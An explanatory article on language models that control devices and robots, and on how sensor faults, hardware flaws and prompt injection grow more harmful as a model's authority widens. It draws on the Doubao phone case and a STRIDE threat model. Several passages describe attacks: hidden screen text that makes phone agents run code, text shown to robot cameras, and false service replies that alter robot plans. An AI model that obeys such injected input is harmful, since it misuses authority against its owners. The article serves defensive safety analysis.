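# Language models in control of devices with vulnerable hardware

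## How a language model comes to control a device

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then, given some text, produces more. Many current models also take in images and video. A model gains control of a device when engineers connect its output to software that operates hardware, so that text from the model can start a motor or turn on a heater. Models now operate phones, home appliances and robots in this way. The hardware in these devices has long-standing weaknesses. Sensors wear out and give wrong readings, bits in memory flip, and a badly written radio driver can give an outsider access. How these weaknesses affect a device controlled by a language model is a newer question, and work on it draws on robotics, computer security and safety engineering.

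The idea of controlling a robot with a language model is slightly older than ChatGPT. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces it to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022, in which a model broke a chore into small steps. To clean up a spill, for instance, the robot first had to get a rag and drive to the spill. Before SayCan, robots mostly followed fixed rules written by engineers. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats, points out that replacing those rules with a neural network introduces failures that classical robotics did not have, because the network may respond differently to the same situation.

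### From sensor to actuator

A wall-mounted home controller with one temperature sensor, one heater and one electric door lock is about the simplest device on which every failure that matters here can occur. A language model reads the temperature and can set the heater and the lock.

A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Suppose a temperature sensor gives 0.5 volts at 0 °C and 0.01 volts more for each degree above that. In a room at 18 °C, it gives 0.68 volts. A converter then turns the voltage into a whole number. If it divides the range from 0 to 3.3 volts into 4,096 steps, the number is 0.68 ÷ 3.3 × 4,096, or about 844. A bus, which is a set of wires with agreed rules for signalling, carries the number to the main processor. There a driver, the software that lets an operating system use a particular kind of hardware, reads the number and converts it back to 18.0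 °C. The operating system passes the temperature to an application, which writes it into the model's input as text, next to the user's request and a description of the functions the model may use.

From this point on, the temperature reading is a few characters of text. They don't record the voltage they came from or whether a working sensor was connected.

The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as setting the heater to 21 degrees. Ordinary software runs the function, ideally after checking the request, and sends a message to a microcontroller, a small computer that does one job. The microcontroller's firmware, the low-level software stored on it that starts and runs its hardware, closes a relay, and current flows into the heater. The heater is an actuator, a part that changes the physical world, like a motor, a valve or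 a door lock. As the room warms, the sensor's voltage rises, and the next reading goes through the same steps.

Robots are controlled in the same way, but with more parts. Huang and colleagues divide the process into three modules and a feedback loop. In the planning module, the language model breaks a goal into actions. The translation module turns the plan into function calls, scripts or basic motor controls, and the execution module, which consists of the motors and grippers, carries them out. The feedback loop returns the outcome to the planner. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of robots with learned behaviour, divides the robot into layers instead. Sensors, actuators and the power supply are at the bottom. Above them are the operating system, drivers and buses, then the models that perceive and plan, and at the top the cloud services that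 train models and send out updates. The survey's central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. They can spread in the home controller, for example, because each stage uses the number it receives from the stage below, and most stages cannot check it independently.

The model often runs on a computer outside the device it controls. Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's current model for robots, runs on cloud servers, so commands arrive with a delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The company also offers a smaller version that runs on the robot. Where the model runs determines which chip has to work correctly and whether control depends on a network connection.

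### Four degrees of authority

A model's authority is the set of device actions that it can cause, whether or not its task needs them. If the model in a home controller can unlock the front door, that action is part of its authority even if the user only ever asks for a warmer room.

A language model can have roughly four degrees of authority over a device, and the lowest is advice. The model produces words, and a person decides whether to act on them. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, a user supplies a picture of some round gauges and asks for the reading on the middle one, and the model answers that the needle points at 0. If the gauge is stuck, the answer is wrong, but somebody still has to walk over and turn the valve, and may notice that the pipe is hot.

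A model that can call a few fixed functions can act without a person in between, but only in the ways its designers listed. The home controller is one example. Another is the system that Al-Safi, Ibrahim and Steenson (2025) describe in *Vega*. They built it at the University of Leeds around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which runs a control server and is wired to sensors and output devices. A separate web application holds the language model. A user types a request in everyday language, the model calls commands on the Pi, the Pi carries them out on the circuit, and the model reports the result. Unlike older home automation, Vega handled conditional requests without any extra code on the Pi. Users of a rule-based service such as IFTTT ("If This Then That") have to work out the rule themselves, whereas Vega's model works it out when the request comes in. The list of functions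 therefore limits which actions can occur, but nobody specifies in advance their order or the sensor reading that will trigger them.

A language model with system permissions over a whole device can use the screen, apps and settings as the owner would. It can do anything the owner's account can do, including using apps installed later, rather than being limited to a list of actions. OpenAI advertised this kind of control when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Understanding Robots quotes the company's claim that "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." The demonstrations included formatting legal documents and navigating the website of the Texas motor vehicle department. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant has similar control over a phone. If the phone has an app for a home controller, the assistant can also operate the heater and the lock connected to it.

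Finally, a model can produce the motions themselves. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes Google DeepMind's newest robot model as one that takes in vision and language and outputs motor control. In practice, the VLA works with a second model, of a kind DeepMind calls "embodied reasoning", which uses the instruction and the video to make a plan. The VLA then generates the movement commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the July 2026 version of the planner as a model for understanding video, orchestrating tasks and coordinating several robots.

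General-purpose language models have recently begun to control robots without the help of a specialised model. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra specifies the exact positions a gripper should move to, and that it briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of models built for the purpose. It had to pause for seconds before each movement, however. Roboticists quoted in the article disagree about whether such models could eventually run a robot alone. Chong Zhang, of ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could end up doing both the reasoning and the moving. Zeyu Shen, of Princeton, thinks such models are too slow to react to sudden changes and too big to fit on a robot, which would still need a small local model for when the connection drops.

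Even a language model that controls a device "directly" may act through other software. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* explains that the models steered the robot by writing and running code, while a separate controller kept it on its feet. Such intermediate software can greatly affect performance. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new control tools that let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in 10 out of 10, with a median time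 of 4 minutes. A bug in this software, or tampering with it, would presumably worsen performance just as noticeably, even if the model stayed the same.

A model's degree of authority therefore depends on how someone has connected it, and the same model can have different degrees of authority in different devices. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several language models with different degrees of authority over a range of bodies, from simple control toys to a robotic arm and a real four-legged Unitree Go2. The models' instructions ranged from abstract commands to direct motor commands.

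*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the model of that name on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid running the model sorted metal brackets into trays with 96 percent success in a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, though only DeepMind's partners can use the model so far. General language models are more uneven. In the Artificial Analysis test, the best of nine, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

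### Where the hardware can be weak

A hardware vulnerability is a flaw in a sensor, chip or memory, or in the drivers, firmware, radios and debug ports tied to them, that an accident or an attacker can trigger. The definition deliberately includes some software, because drivers and firmware are so closely tied to their hardware that a flaw in either is in practice a flaw in both.

Such flaws can lie in the sensors, or in the chip and memory that run the model. A flaw in a sensor puts a false number at the start of the path, and every later stage then works correctly on bad data. A flaw in the chip or memory disturbs the calculation itself. A model consists of a very large number of stored values, and a change to some of them can change its output even when the temperature reading was right. If the model runs in the cloud, this hardware is in a data centre, but a local model runs in the box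 on the wall, where a visitor can reach it.

The remaining places where flaws can occur are drivers, firmware, radios and debug ports (the connectors engineers use to inspect and reprogram a chip). Flaws there can alter what reaches the model, as a sensor flaw does. They can also let an attacker bypass the model. For example, someone who controls the lock's firmware can open the door without a tool call, however well the model behaves.

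Prompt injection, which often occurs alongside hardware flaws, is text in a model's input data that the model treats as an instruction. The flaw is in the model, which receives data and instructions in one stream, but the text can arrive through hardware, such as a camera that captures a written sign or a radio that accepts a message from outside the house. Huang and colleagues list the three common kinds of attack on robots run by language models: prompt injection, backdoors (harmful behaviours planted in a model and set off by a trigger) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's rules).

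Developers have made progress against jailbreaks. DeepMind released a set of disguised unsafe orders alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, and with the company's Gemini 4 Argon model supervising the robot, the system resisted nearly all of them (99.5 percent according to Infobae, 98.8 percent according to UA.News). But in those tests the danger is hidden in the wording of an order, whereas a false temperature reading can make a harmless order dangerous. A model that refuses every disguised order in the set will still obey "Keep the room at 21 degrees" when the thermometer is broken. Feng and colleagues make the general point that an attack on perception can lead to an unsafe action that no check on the meaning of the words detects.

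### Accidents and attacks

Engineers have long treated safety, which deals with random failures, separately from security, which deals with deliberate ones, although Feng and colleagues note that Chinese has a single word for both. A sensor fault is an accidental wrong reading, such as a stuck value, slow drift, bias or missing data, while spoofing means deliberately making a sensor report something false.

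Inside the device, an accidental fault and a deliberate attack can be impossible to tell apart. For example, the home controller's converter sends the reading 844 in binary. If the digit that stands for 256 changes from one to zero on the bus, the driver receives 588 and calculates a temperature of about −2.6 °C. Electrical noise from a bad contact could cause this, and so could someone tampering with the wiring. Either way, the model receives the same input and the sensible response to a freezing room is the same tool call, which turns the heater on full in a room that was at 18 °C. Feng and colleagues give an equivalent example for lidar, the laser scanner that many robots and cars use to measure distance, where a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception and then the same collision.

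Huang and colleagues observe that whether a robot's action is safe depends on its situation, since "move forward" is fine in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A list of words that are harmful anywhere, which a chatbot's developer can use, is therefore not enough for a robot. Safety also depends on where the cliff is, and the model gets that information only from the sensors. The robot's motion is also poor evidence of whether a fault caused it, because these models' behavior varies even without one. Huang and colleagues cite research in which "pick up the red ball from the table" and "grab the red ball off the table" could lead a robot to behave differently.

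The cause still matters when choosing a defence. A manufacturer can measure how often random faults occur, and a second sensor helps against them because two independent parts seldom fail in the same way at the same time. But an attacker can wait for the worst moment, try again after a failure, and fool both sensors at once.

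## Why more authority makes a hardware flaw more harmful

A thermometer that reads 20 degrees too low is a nuisance if it only puts a wrong number on a display, but it is dangerous if the reading determines how long a heater stays on. The fault is the same in both cases, but the harm depends on what the rest of the system can do in response. A short formula shows how much of the harm comes from the model's authority rather than from the failed part.

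### The expected loss from a flaw

Risk analysts commonly estimate the cost of a danger by multiplying how likely it is by how much damage it does. For a device controlled by a language model, the expected loss in one year is:

> Expected loss = the sum, over all flaws f, of p(f) × (the sum, over all permitted actions a, of q(a given f) × L(a))

Here p(f) is the chance that an accident or an attacker triggers flaw f during the year. The model's authority is the set of actions it is permitted to take. For each permitted action a, q(a given f) is the chance that the model takes it because flaw f has misled the model, and L(a) is the harm the action would cause.

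The same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so L(a) has to mean the harm the action does in the situation where the model wrongly takes it. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of how robots with learned behaviour fail, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) also warn that steps which are safe one at a time can be unsafe together. An "action" in the sum may therefore have to be a whole sequence of tool calls.

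Suppose an engineer gives the model more functions but doesn't change the hardware. The thermometer is no more likely to break than before, so the chance p(f) stays the same. The inner sum keeps all its old terms, and each new function adds a term that is zero or positive. The expected loss therefore rises if the flaw could lead the model to use any of the new functions wrongly and doing so would cause a loss.

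The exception is that a new function may replace a harmful action instead of adding to it. A model that gains the ability to cut the power or phone the owner might do that when it would otherwise have turned up the heat, which lowers q for the more damaging action. The argument against giving a model more functions is therefore much weaker when those functions let it stop things.

More authority can also raise p(f) when attacks are deliberate. A burglar gains little by fooling a thermometer if the false reading can only shift a room's temperature between 15 and 24 degrees, but has more reason to try if it might lead a model to open the front door.

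### A worked example

Hypothetical numbers for the home controller can show the size of the effect. Its sensor fails in 2 percent of years, reading too low in half of those failures and too high in the other half.

Suppose first that the model may only choose a room temperature between 15 and 24 degrees, and the heater's own thermostat keeps the room at that temperature. A false reading can lead the model to choose a poor setting, with a 50 percent chance of wasting $50 of energy.

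Now suppose the model sets the heater's power directly, with no independent cut-out, and also operates the lock. If the reading is too low, the model may run the heater at full power for hours, with a 50 percent chance of a fire that costs $20,000. If the reading is too high, there is a 20 percent chance that the model infers a fire, unlocks the door to let people out, and lets in a thief who takes $2,000 worth of goods.

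| What the model may do | Sensor fault | Chance per year | Chance of harm, given the fault | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 15 to 24 degrees | Low or high | 2% | 50% | $50 | $0.50 |
| Set heater power directly | Low | 1% | 50% | $20,000 | $100 |
| Operate the lock | High | 1% | 20% | $2,000 | $4 |

With the wider authority, the expected loss is $104 a year, 208 times as much as with the narrow one, even though the sensor and its failure rate are the same. Poor settings could still waste some energy, but that would add at most 50 cents. To get the loss back to 50 cents by improving the sensor alone, the manufacturer would need one that failed about once in 10,400 years instead of once in 50.

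The comparison does not depend much on the exact figures. If the chance of a fire after a low reading were 5 percent instead of 50, the total would drop to $14, still 28 times the loss under narrow authority. In the table, taking away direct control of the heater saves $100 a year, compared with $4 for taking away control of the lock.

### Links between functions that used to be separate

In an older house, the thermometer connects only to the heater and the keypad only to the lock, so a thermometer fault cannot open the door. In the formula, q(unlock given a thermometer fault) is zero. With the model in the example, it is 10 percent, because half of the faults give high readings and the model unlocks the door in response to a fifth of those.

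Nobody designed a link between the temperature sensor and the lock. It exists because the model receives the temperature, can operate the lock, and has learned from its training text that people need to get out of burning houses, so a false high reading could lead it to unlock the door. If five sensors each control one actuator, there are five paths along which a false reading can cause a wrong action. If one model reads all five sensors and controls all five actuators, there are 25. Most of the new paths may be harmless, but a safety engineer has to consider all of them without a list of rules to read.

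The same change happens on a larger scale in phones. A phone's operating system normally keeps apps apart, so that a game cannot read bank messages. *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes how an agent with access to the whole screen brings these separate services together. It cites Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, who argues that users looking for convenience unknowingly give a single agent information that was once scattered across many apps. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has similarly complained about agents that join services and mix their data.

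These links are also why people want such agents. An assistant would be of little use if it could not read a dinner invitation in one app and book a taxi in another. Sacks quotes the strategist Nate Jones, who says that a useful agent needs fairly broad permissions and that broad permissions create a large area to attack.

### Valid commands from bad data

A faulty thermometer has no authority over the lock. The lock would reject any message from it for lacking the right credentials. But when the model reads the false temperature and asks for the door to open, its request has the correct format, comes from the correct account and calls a function the model is allowed to use, so the lock's software accepts it.

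Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority for good reasons, but something without that authority causes the program to misuse it. Ordinary access control doesn't catch the misuse because it checks only who is sending a command and whether the sender has permission, and the model is the sender and has permission. The term fits accidents as well as attacks, since a worn-out sensor can mislead the program without anyone intending it.

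Researchers have measured this problem on phones, where misleading data reaches the model through the screen. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine widely used phone agents, some built in by manufacturers and others developed independently or for research. They assumed the attacker had only an ordinary-looking app on the victim's phone, without administrator rights. All nine agents were vulnerable, and the worst failed against eight of the 11 kinds of attack tested. None withstood misleading pop-ups or invisible elements laid over the screen. The effects ranged from agents straying from their task to attackers taking it over completely.

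Later tests showed even more clearly how an app can use an agent's authority. The Hacker News' *Open-Source Android AI Agents Could Let Invisible Screen Text Run Code* (2026) reports that Zidong Zhang and colleagues tried seven attacks on five open-source programs with which a model operates an Android phone from a PC. At least six attacks worked against each program. In four of the five, a phone app could start a harmless test program on the PC by showing text to the model, and this worked in 20 out of 20 trials. The app had no authority over the PC itself, so it relied on the agent's.

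A phone's display does not show every part of the image that its software produces. Zhang found that all five programs acted on text in the hidden parts, which the person holding the phone could not have seen. Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using these techniques outside a controlled setting.

These experiments used hostile text rather than faulty hardware, and some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. They are still useful evidence about hardware flaws because they isolate the step where a model with strong authority acts on unreliable input.

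### The same error in many devices

When a company puts one model into thousands of devices, all the devices share its mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 homes have the controller with wide authority, and that their sensors fail independently. In an average year, about 200 sensors fail, 100 of them read low, and 50 homes have a fire. Together with about 20 thefts, the fires bring the total loss to $1.04 million, or $104 per home.

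But the 50 percent chance of a fire can mean two different things. The model may respond badly to about half of the low readings, more or less at random. Or there may be a 50 percent chance that this version of the model responds badly to low readings in every home, in which case there will be either about 100 fires that year or none. If the sensor faults also have a common cause, such as a bad driver update that makes every thermometer read low at once, there may be either no fires or 10,000, which is more than any fire brigade can attend in one winter. The average yearly loss from fires is $1 million in all of these cases, but in the last one it comes from a 1-in-200 chance of losing $200 million.

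Real models would not repeat an error this perfectly, because small differences in wording can change what they do. Older devices can share faults too, since a maker may install the same firmware in all of them. The model is one more thing the devices share, and one model can serve products from many manufacturers. The company can also correct the model everywhere with a single update, which is easier than visiting each of 10,000 thermostats.

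Updates to whole fleets have begun to attract regulation. On 6 November 2026, China's industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with built-in agents (周, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, Xinhua news agency). According to IThome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, a manufacturer must submit a plan before upgrading the agent over the air, stating, among other things, the timing, the number and type of users, and the security measures. It may formally offer the service only after the ministry has arranged an expert review. The notice covers telecommunications devices, so a company that updates heaters or robots would not have to follow this procedure.

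### Paths from an input to an unsafe motion

A home controller has so few parts that one person can trace every path through it, but a robot is complex enough that engineers need a method, such as threat modelling. They draw the system as a diagram, mark each place where data passes from something the owner does not control into something the owner does control, and list what could go wrong there. A widely used checklist for this is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

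*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies STRIDE to a ground robot that takes its plans from a language model. A server near the robot collects sensor data, writes the model's input and turns the model's plans into commands. The model runs in the cloud. The server also receives video from a fixed camera, and both the server and the model can consult outside information services. Data crosses a boundary in six places: between the user and the server, the server and the cloud model, the camera and the server, the outside services and the system, the server and the robot (over a wireless link), and the robot and its surroundings.

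Security specialists usually divide threats to such a system into ordinary network attacks, tricks that fool machine vision, and hostile instructions to the language model. Nagaraja and colleagues found that all three arise at the same points, where data passes from one part of the system to another. Over the wireless link, for example, an attacker might alter commands going to the robot or sensor data coming back, and the robot's camera might send an image of a sign with an instruction written on it.

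The study then describes three routes from an outside input to a dangerous movement. In the shortest, a user types a malicious request. The server checks the form of the request but cannot judge its intent, so it adds the current scene and the safety rules and sends everything to the cloud model. If the model follows the request over the safety rules, it returns an unsafe plan, the server converts the plan into commands, and the robot drives towards an obstacle or into a forbidden area. No component independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training to refuse, which the request is designed to defeat.

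An attacker can also place text or specially designed images in view of the fixed camera. Software on the server turns the video into a description of the scene, which becomes part of the model's input. In an older robot, a misleading image might cause the software to mistake one object for another, but here it can change the whole plan through prompt injection.

The robot's owner cannot see the remaining route. While planning, the cloud model consults an outside service, and the answer includes a false policy update, for instance that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in a certain zone. The server receives only the finished plan, with no record that the model consulted anything, so it cannot check the answer.

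Each route starts with an image or text, but a hardware flaw can let an attacker interfere with any of them at a later point. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attacker with physical access who inserts a device between a camera and the robot's processor, where it can alter the pictures before any software can check them. They also consider false status messages, which could indicate to the server that the robot had avoided an obstacle when it had not. If somebody jams the wireless link and the robot has no fail-safe, it may keep carrying out its last command indefinitely.

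All of these routes end at the server's last step, where it sends commands without checking that speeds and destinations are within safe limits. It also doesn't check whether the current mission needs the skill the model calls, so a robot on an inspection round could use its gripper simply because the gripper is in its skill library. In terms of the formula, the missing checks leave the set of permitted actions much larger than the task requires.

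If the server saves planted text in its memory of the session, the text may also reappear in later plans without any further action by the attacker. Because none of the components keeps a tamper-evident log, investigators could not determine after an accident whether the user, the model, a sensor or the network caused it.

The study analyzes a design on paper and lists tests on a physical robot as a next step, but each route rests on at least one published attack. The first draws on RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two projects in which researchers used prompts to make real robots take harmful actions. The analysis shows which routes exist but not how often attacks along them would succeed, so it cannot supply values for p or q.

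### The Doubao phone

ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant is a commercial product with very wide authority, which other companies have tried to reduce. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, developed the assistant with the phone maker ZTE. Their first handset, the Nubia M153, went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan, about $495. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that the handset was available only to developers and industry professionals. It sold out the next day, according to Zaobao's *豆包手机将批量上市 样机曾引发巨大争议*. At a user's request, the assistant could move between apps to compare prices, place an order or reply to messages.

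The assistant's authority came from an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers usually reserve for their own system software. Experts quoted by Li and colleagues said that it let the assistant read the screen and simulate touches, and so in effect control the phone. Most software that works with another app uses an interface provided by the app's developer and can do only what that interface allows, but Doubao did not need one. Sacks writes that its taps were indistinguishable from a person's, and that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. By contrast, Samsung's Galaxy S26, which Chinese media have compared to the Doubao phone, relies mainly on access that app developers have granted.

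Within days, WeChat warned users who ran it through the assistant about an abnormal login environment and logged them out. WeChat combines messaging, payments and many other services, and daily life in China is difficult without it. Its owner, Tencent, said it had taken no deliberate action and that existing security controls might have been responsible. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank asked users to turn the assistant off. Taobao, a shopping site, and Alipay, a payment service, also imposed restrictions.

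ByteDance's Doubao team replied on 3 December. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission but said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent. The team also said that the assistant would not make payments or confirm anyone's identity on the user's behalf, and that the company would not store screen contents in the cloud or train models on them.

Consent settles who gave the model its authority, but it doesn't make the model less likely to act on false information or reduce the harm if it does. Leaving payments to the user removes one of the most harmful actions the model could take, provided that the model recognises every payment screen. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist whom SMU (Singapore Management University) quoted at the time, was also concerned about who would be accountable for errors if an agent acted without the user's explicit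 approval.

ByteDance then withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制？* reports that the team announced limits on phone control in "some scenarios" so that technology, industry acceptance and user experience could develop together. In January 2026 Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told employees that sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible, according to World Journal's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式*. Doubao again answered that it acted only with the user's authorisation.

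ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao Phone Assistant in September 2026, on the Nubia NaviX Ultra phone. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) describes the phone-control feature as a beta. The release came with a protocol, SAEP, that lets app developers declare what the assistant may do. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* explains that developers can set permissions for an app, a page or an intended action. For example, they can forbid the assistant to type, change settings or delete things.

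For the first 30 days, the assistant would in principle leave an app alone unless its developer had agreed. Doubao now gradually extends the assistant to apps whose developers have not refused, in order of risk (萬, *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*). By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, 65 of them linked to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba. Users can still open these apps by hand (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*), but the assistant may not tap or swipe in them.

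On 22 October the list grew to 166, according to ifeng's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026). The additions included Roborock, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and Hikvision, which makes security cameras. The smart-home security brand Ezviz had already refused. Each refusal removes one way to reach equipment in the home from the phone. ByteDance also began to restrict the assistant in all financial apps, a decision it had previously left to their developers.

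The industry ministry's November notice is stricter than SAEP about developer consent. IThome reports that under the notice, an agent may not force its way into an app whose developer has not declared consent. SAEP treats a developer's silence as permission once the 30 days are over. It is unclear from the notice whether the ministry's rule covers simulated taps, but if it does, ByteDance will have to change that default.

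These refusals had commercial motives as well as safety ones. If people shop by talking to Doubao, Taobao loses some control over which products they see, and some advertising revenue. UDN's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕* notes that Tencent and Alibaba are developing their own agents, and that Tencent is working with phone makers on authorised access to some WeChat functions. The number of refusals is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Doubao is. The case does show that an assistant's authority can be greatly reduced without any repair to the phone. In early December 2025 the assistant on the M153 could tap through a banking app, while the one on the NaviX Ultra should not be able to, even though both phones have ordinary hardware that can fail.

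### Attackers who already control the device

One objection is that an attacker who has taken over a device, for instance through its firmware, does not need its language model.

The formula can account for this objection if we list, for each flaw, the actions that an attacker can cause directly. The model's authority adds to the harm only through actions that are not on the list. If the list includes everything the model can do, the objection is correct, and narrowing the model's authority will not reduce the loss from that flaw. This applies to a flaw that gives full control of the operating system, or of the microcontroller that drives all the actuators. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that their attackers do not begin with privileged control of the system.

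Many flaws give an attacker much less direct control. Someone who can fool the thermometer can directly cause only a false reading, and any further effect depends on the model. The ordinary phone app in Wu and colleagues' tests had few powers of its own and gained the rest by misdirecting the agent. The objection also doesn't apply to accidental faults, because a worn-out sensor involves no attacker who could use a more direct route.

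Suppose the thermometer is a separate wireless device and an attacker takes full control of its firmware. The thermometer can only report temperatures, but if a model uses those reports to run the heater and the lock, the attacker can use false readings to gain partial control of both. Connecting more products to one model therefore makes taking over even the cheapest product more valuable to an attacker.

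### Models that notice the fault

Another objection is that a capable model may make hardware flaws less harmful. A simple thermostat that reads −2.6 °C will heat the room for as long as the reading lasts. A language model could compare that reading with the 18 °C recorded a minute earlier and with the mild weather. Because houses do not cool by 20 degrees in a minute, it could leave the heater alone and alert the owner that the sensor seems to be broken.

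This would lower q. Let d be the share of harmful cases that the model catches in time. In the example, the expected loss with wide authority becomes (1 − d) × $104 a year. To match the 50 cents of the narrow design, d would have to be at least 99.5 percent. A model that caught 90 percent of these cases would still leave an expected loss of $10.40 a year. The same model could also use its judgement within the narrow range, so good detection is a reason to use a capable model but not to give it direct control of the heater.

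Today's systems also probably don't give a model the information it would need. Ma and colleagues observe that robots rarely pass uncertainty from perception to planning and control, so they often act forcefully on doubtful data when they should slow down or look again. Zhang's team found that a model accepted the attack's false message about the state of the phone.

The objection is strongest when a fault produces missing data, impossible values or a sudden contradiction with another source, and the model has a safe response available, such as switching off or asking a person. It is weaker for a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week, because each reading looks reasonable next to the previous one, and for an attacker who keeps the false values plausible. It hardly applies to a fault in the chip or memory that runs the model, which can disturb the calculation needed to detect it.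 A flaw in the lock's firmware takes effect after the model has made its decision, and the model may not detect it until a later message shows that the door is open.

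## How false sensor readings become wrong actions

A driver that passes a temperature to a language model as "18.0" leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know before trusting the number. The sensor may be accurate only to within half a degree. The reading may be four minutes old, or the driver may have failed three times to read the sensor before succeeding. The device's low-level software often has this information, but the model receives it only if a programmer writes code to pass it on.

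### What a reading loses on the way to the model

One step of the converter in the home controller corresponds to about 0.08 °C, so the driver can reasonably print one decimal place. But a cheap sensor may be off by half a degree or more, however fine the converter's steps are. The text "18.0" does not show whether the reading came from such a sensor or from a laboratory instrument.

A reading without a time stamp looks current however old it is, and adding a time stamp only partly solves the problem. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an assistant looks something up, time passes, and the user asks a follow-up question. People judged whether the assistant should look again or answer from what it already had, and the team kept the cases with clear agreement. Without time stamps, the models did about as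 well as random guessing, which would score 50 percent. With a time stamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65 percent. Prompts about elapsed time did little for most models, although extra training showed promise. For a home controller, having ordinary software discard old readings is probably safer than relying on the model to do so.

A function that returns a bare number omits the units and any indication of whether the sensor is working properly. The DS18B20, a popular digital thermometer chip, holds the value 85 °C from power-up until its first measurement. A programmer who knows the chip will write code to ignore that value. Without such code, the model receives "85.0" for a room at 18 °C.

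Camera images lose similar information. Electronics inside the camera adjust the brightness and colour, and some cameras also correct for shaking. The model receives the finished picture, usually without a record of these corrections or of any data lost on the way.

Numbers are also awkward for a language model, whose software splits text into short fragments before processing it. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested four models on 576 cases in which correct sensor data contradicted a person's statement. In one, smartwatch motion data indicated that the wearer was walking, while the wearer claimed to be sitting at a desk. When the task was to recognise an activity from numerical data, the models' answers agreed with the person 88.8 to 100 percent of the time, and the larger models, with up to 35 billion parameters, had the same problem.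 The models made this error less often when the sensor data came in a form with a more obvious meaning.

This tendency to override the sensor could help when a thermometer is broken and the owner says the room is already warm. But the models chose based on the format of the evidence rather than its quality, so they would presumably override a working sensor just as readily.

Designers can restore some of the lost information. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, found that models detected faults in industrial sensor data best when given summary statistics instead of raw values. In the home controller, the driver could send "18.0 °C, accurate to 0.5 degrees, measured 20 seconds ago, between 17.8 and 18.3 over the past hour". This adds one line of text and gives the model something to check the reading against.

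### Common sensor faults

A stuck sensor keeps returning the same value. If the thermometer sticks at 17 degrees and the user has asked for 21, the model may keep heating however hot the room gets. If it sticks at 21, the model leaves the heater off even during a frost. The fault is hard to spot when the room's temperature is steady, because a working sensor's reading would hardly change either.

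Drift is a slow change in the error. A thermometer whose reading falls by a tenth of a degree a week reads 5.2 degrees too low after a year, and a model aiming for 21 degrees then heats the room to about 26. A bias is a constant error, often due to poor calibration or a bad location. A thermometer directly above a radiator might read four degrees too high, so the same model would stop heating at 17. A bias in the position of a robot's camera can make the robot misjudge the location of every object it reaches for.

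A unit error can turn a correct measurement into a very wrong one. Suppose a room is at 18 °C and a replacement driver returns the temperature in Fahrenheit, as 64.4. If the model takes that number as Celsius, the room appears dangerously hot, and the model could unlock the door as if there were a fire. In the opposite case, the driver returns 18 and the model takes it as Fahrenheit, which is about −8 °C, so it runs the heater at full power.

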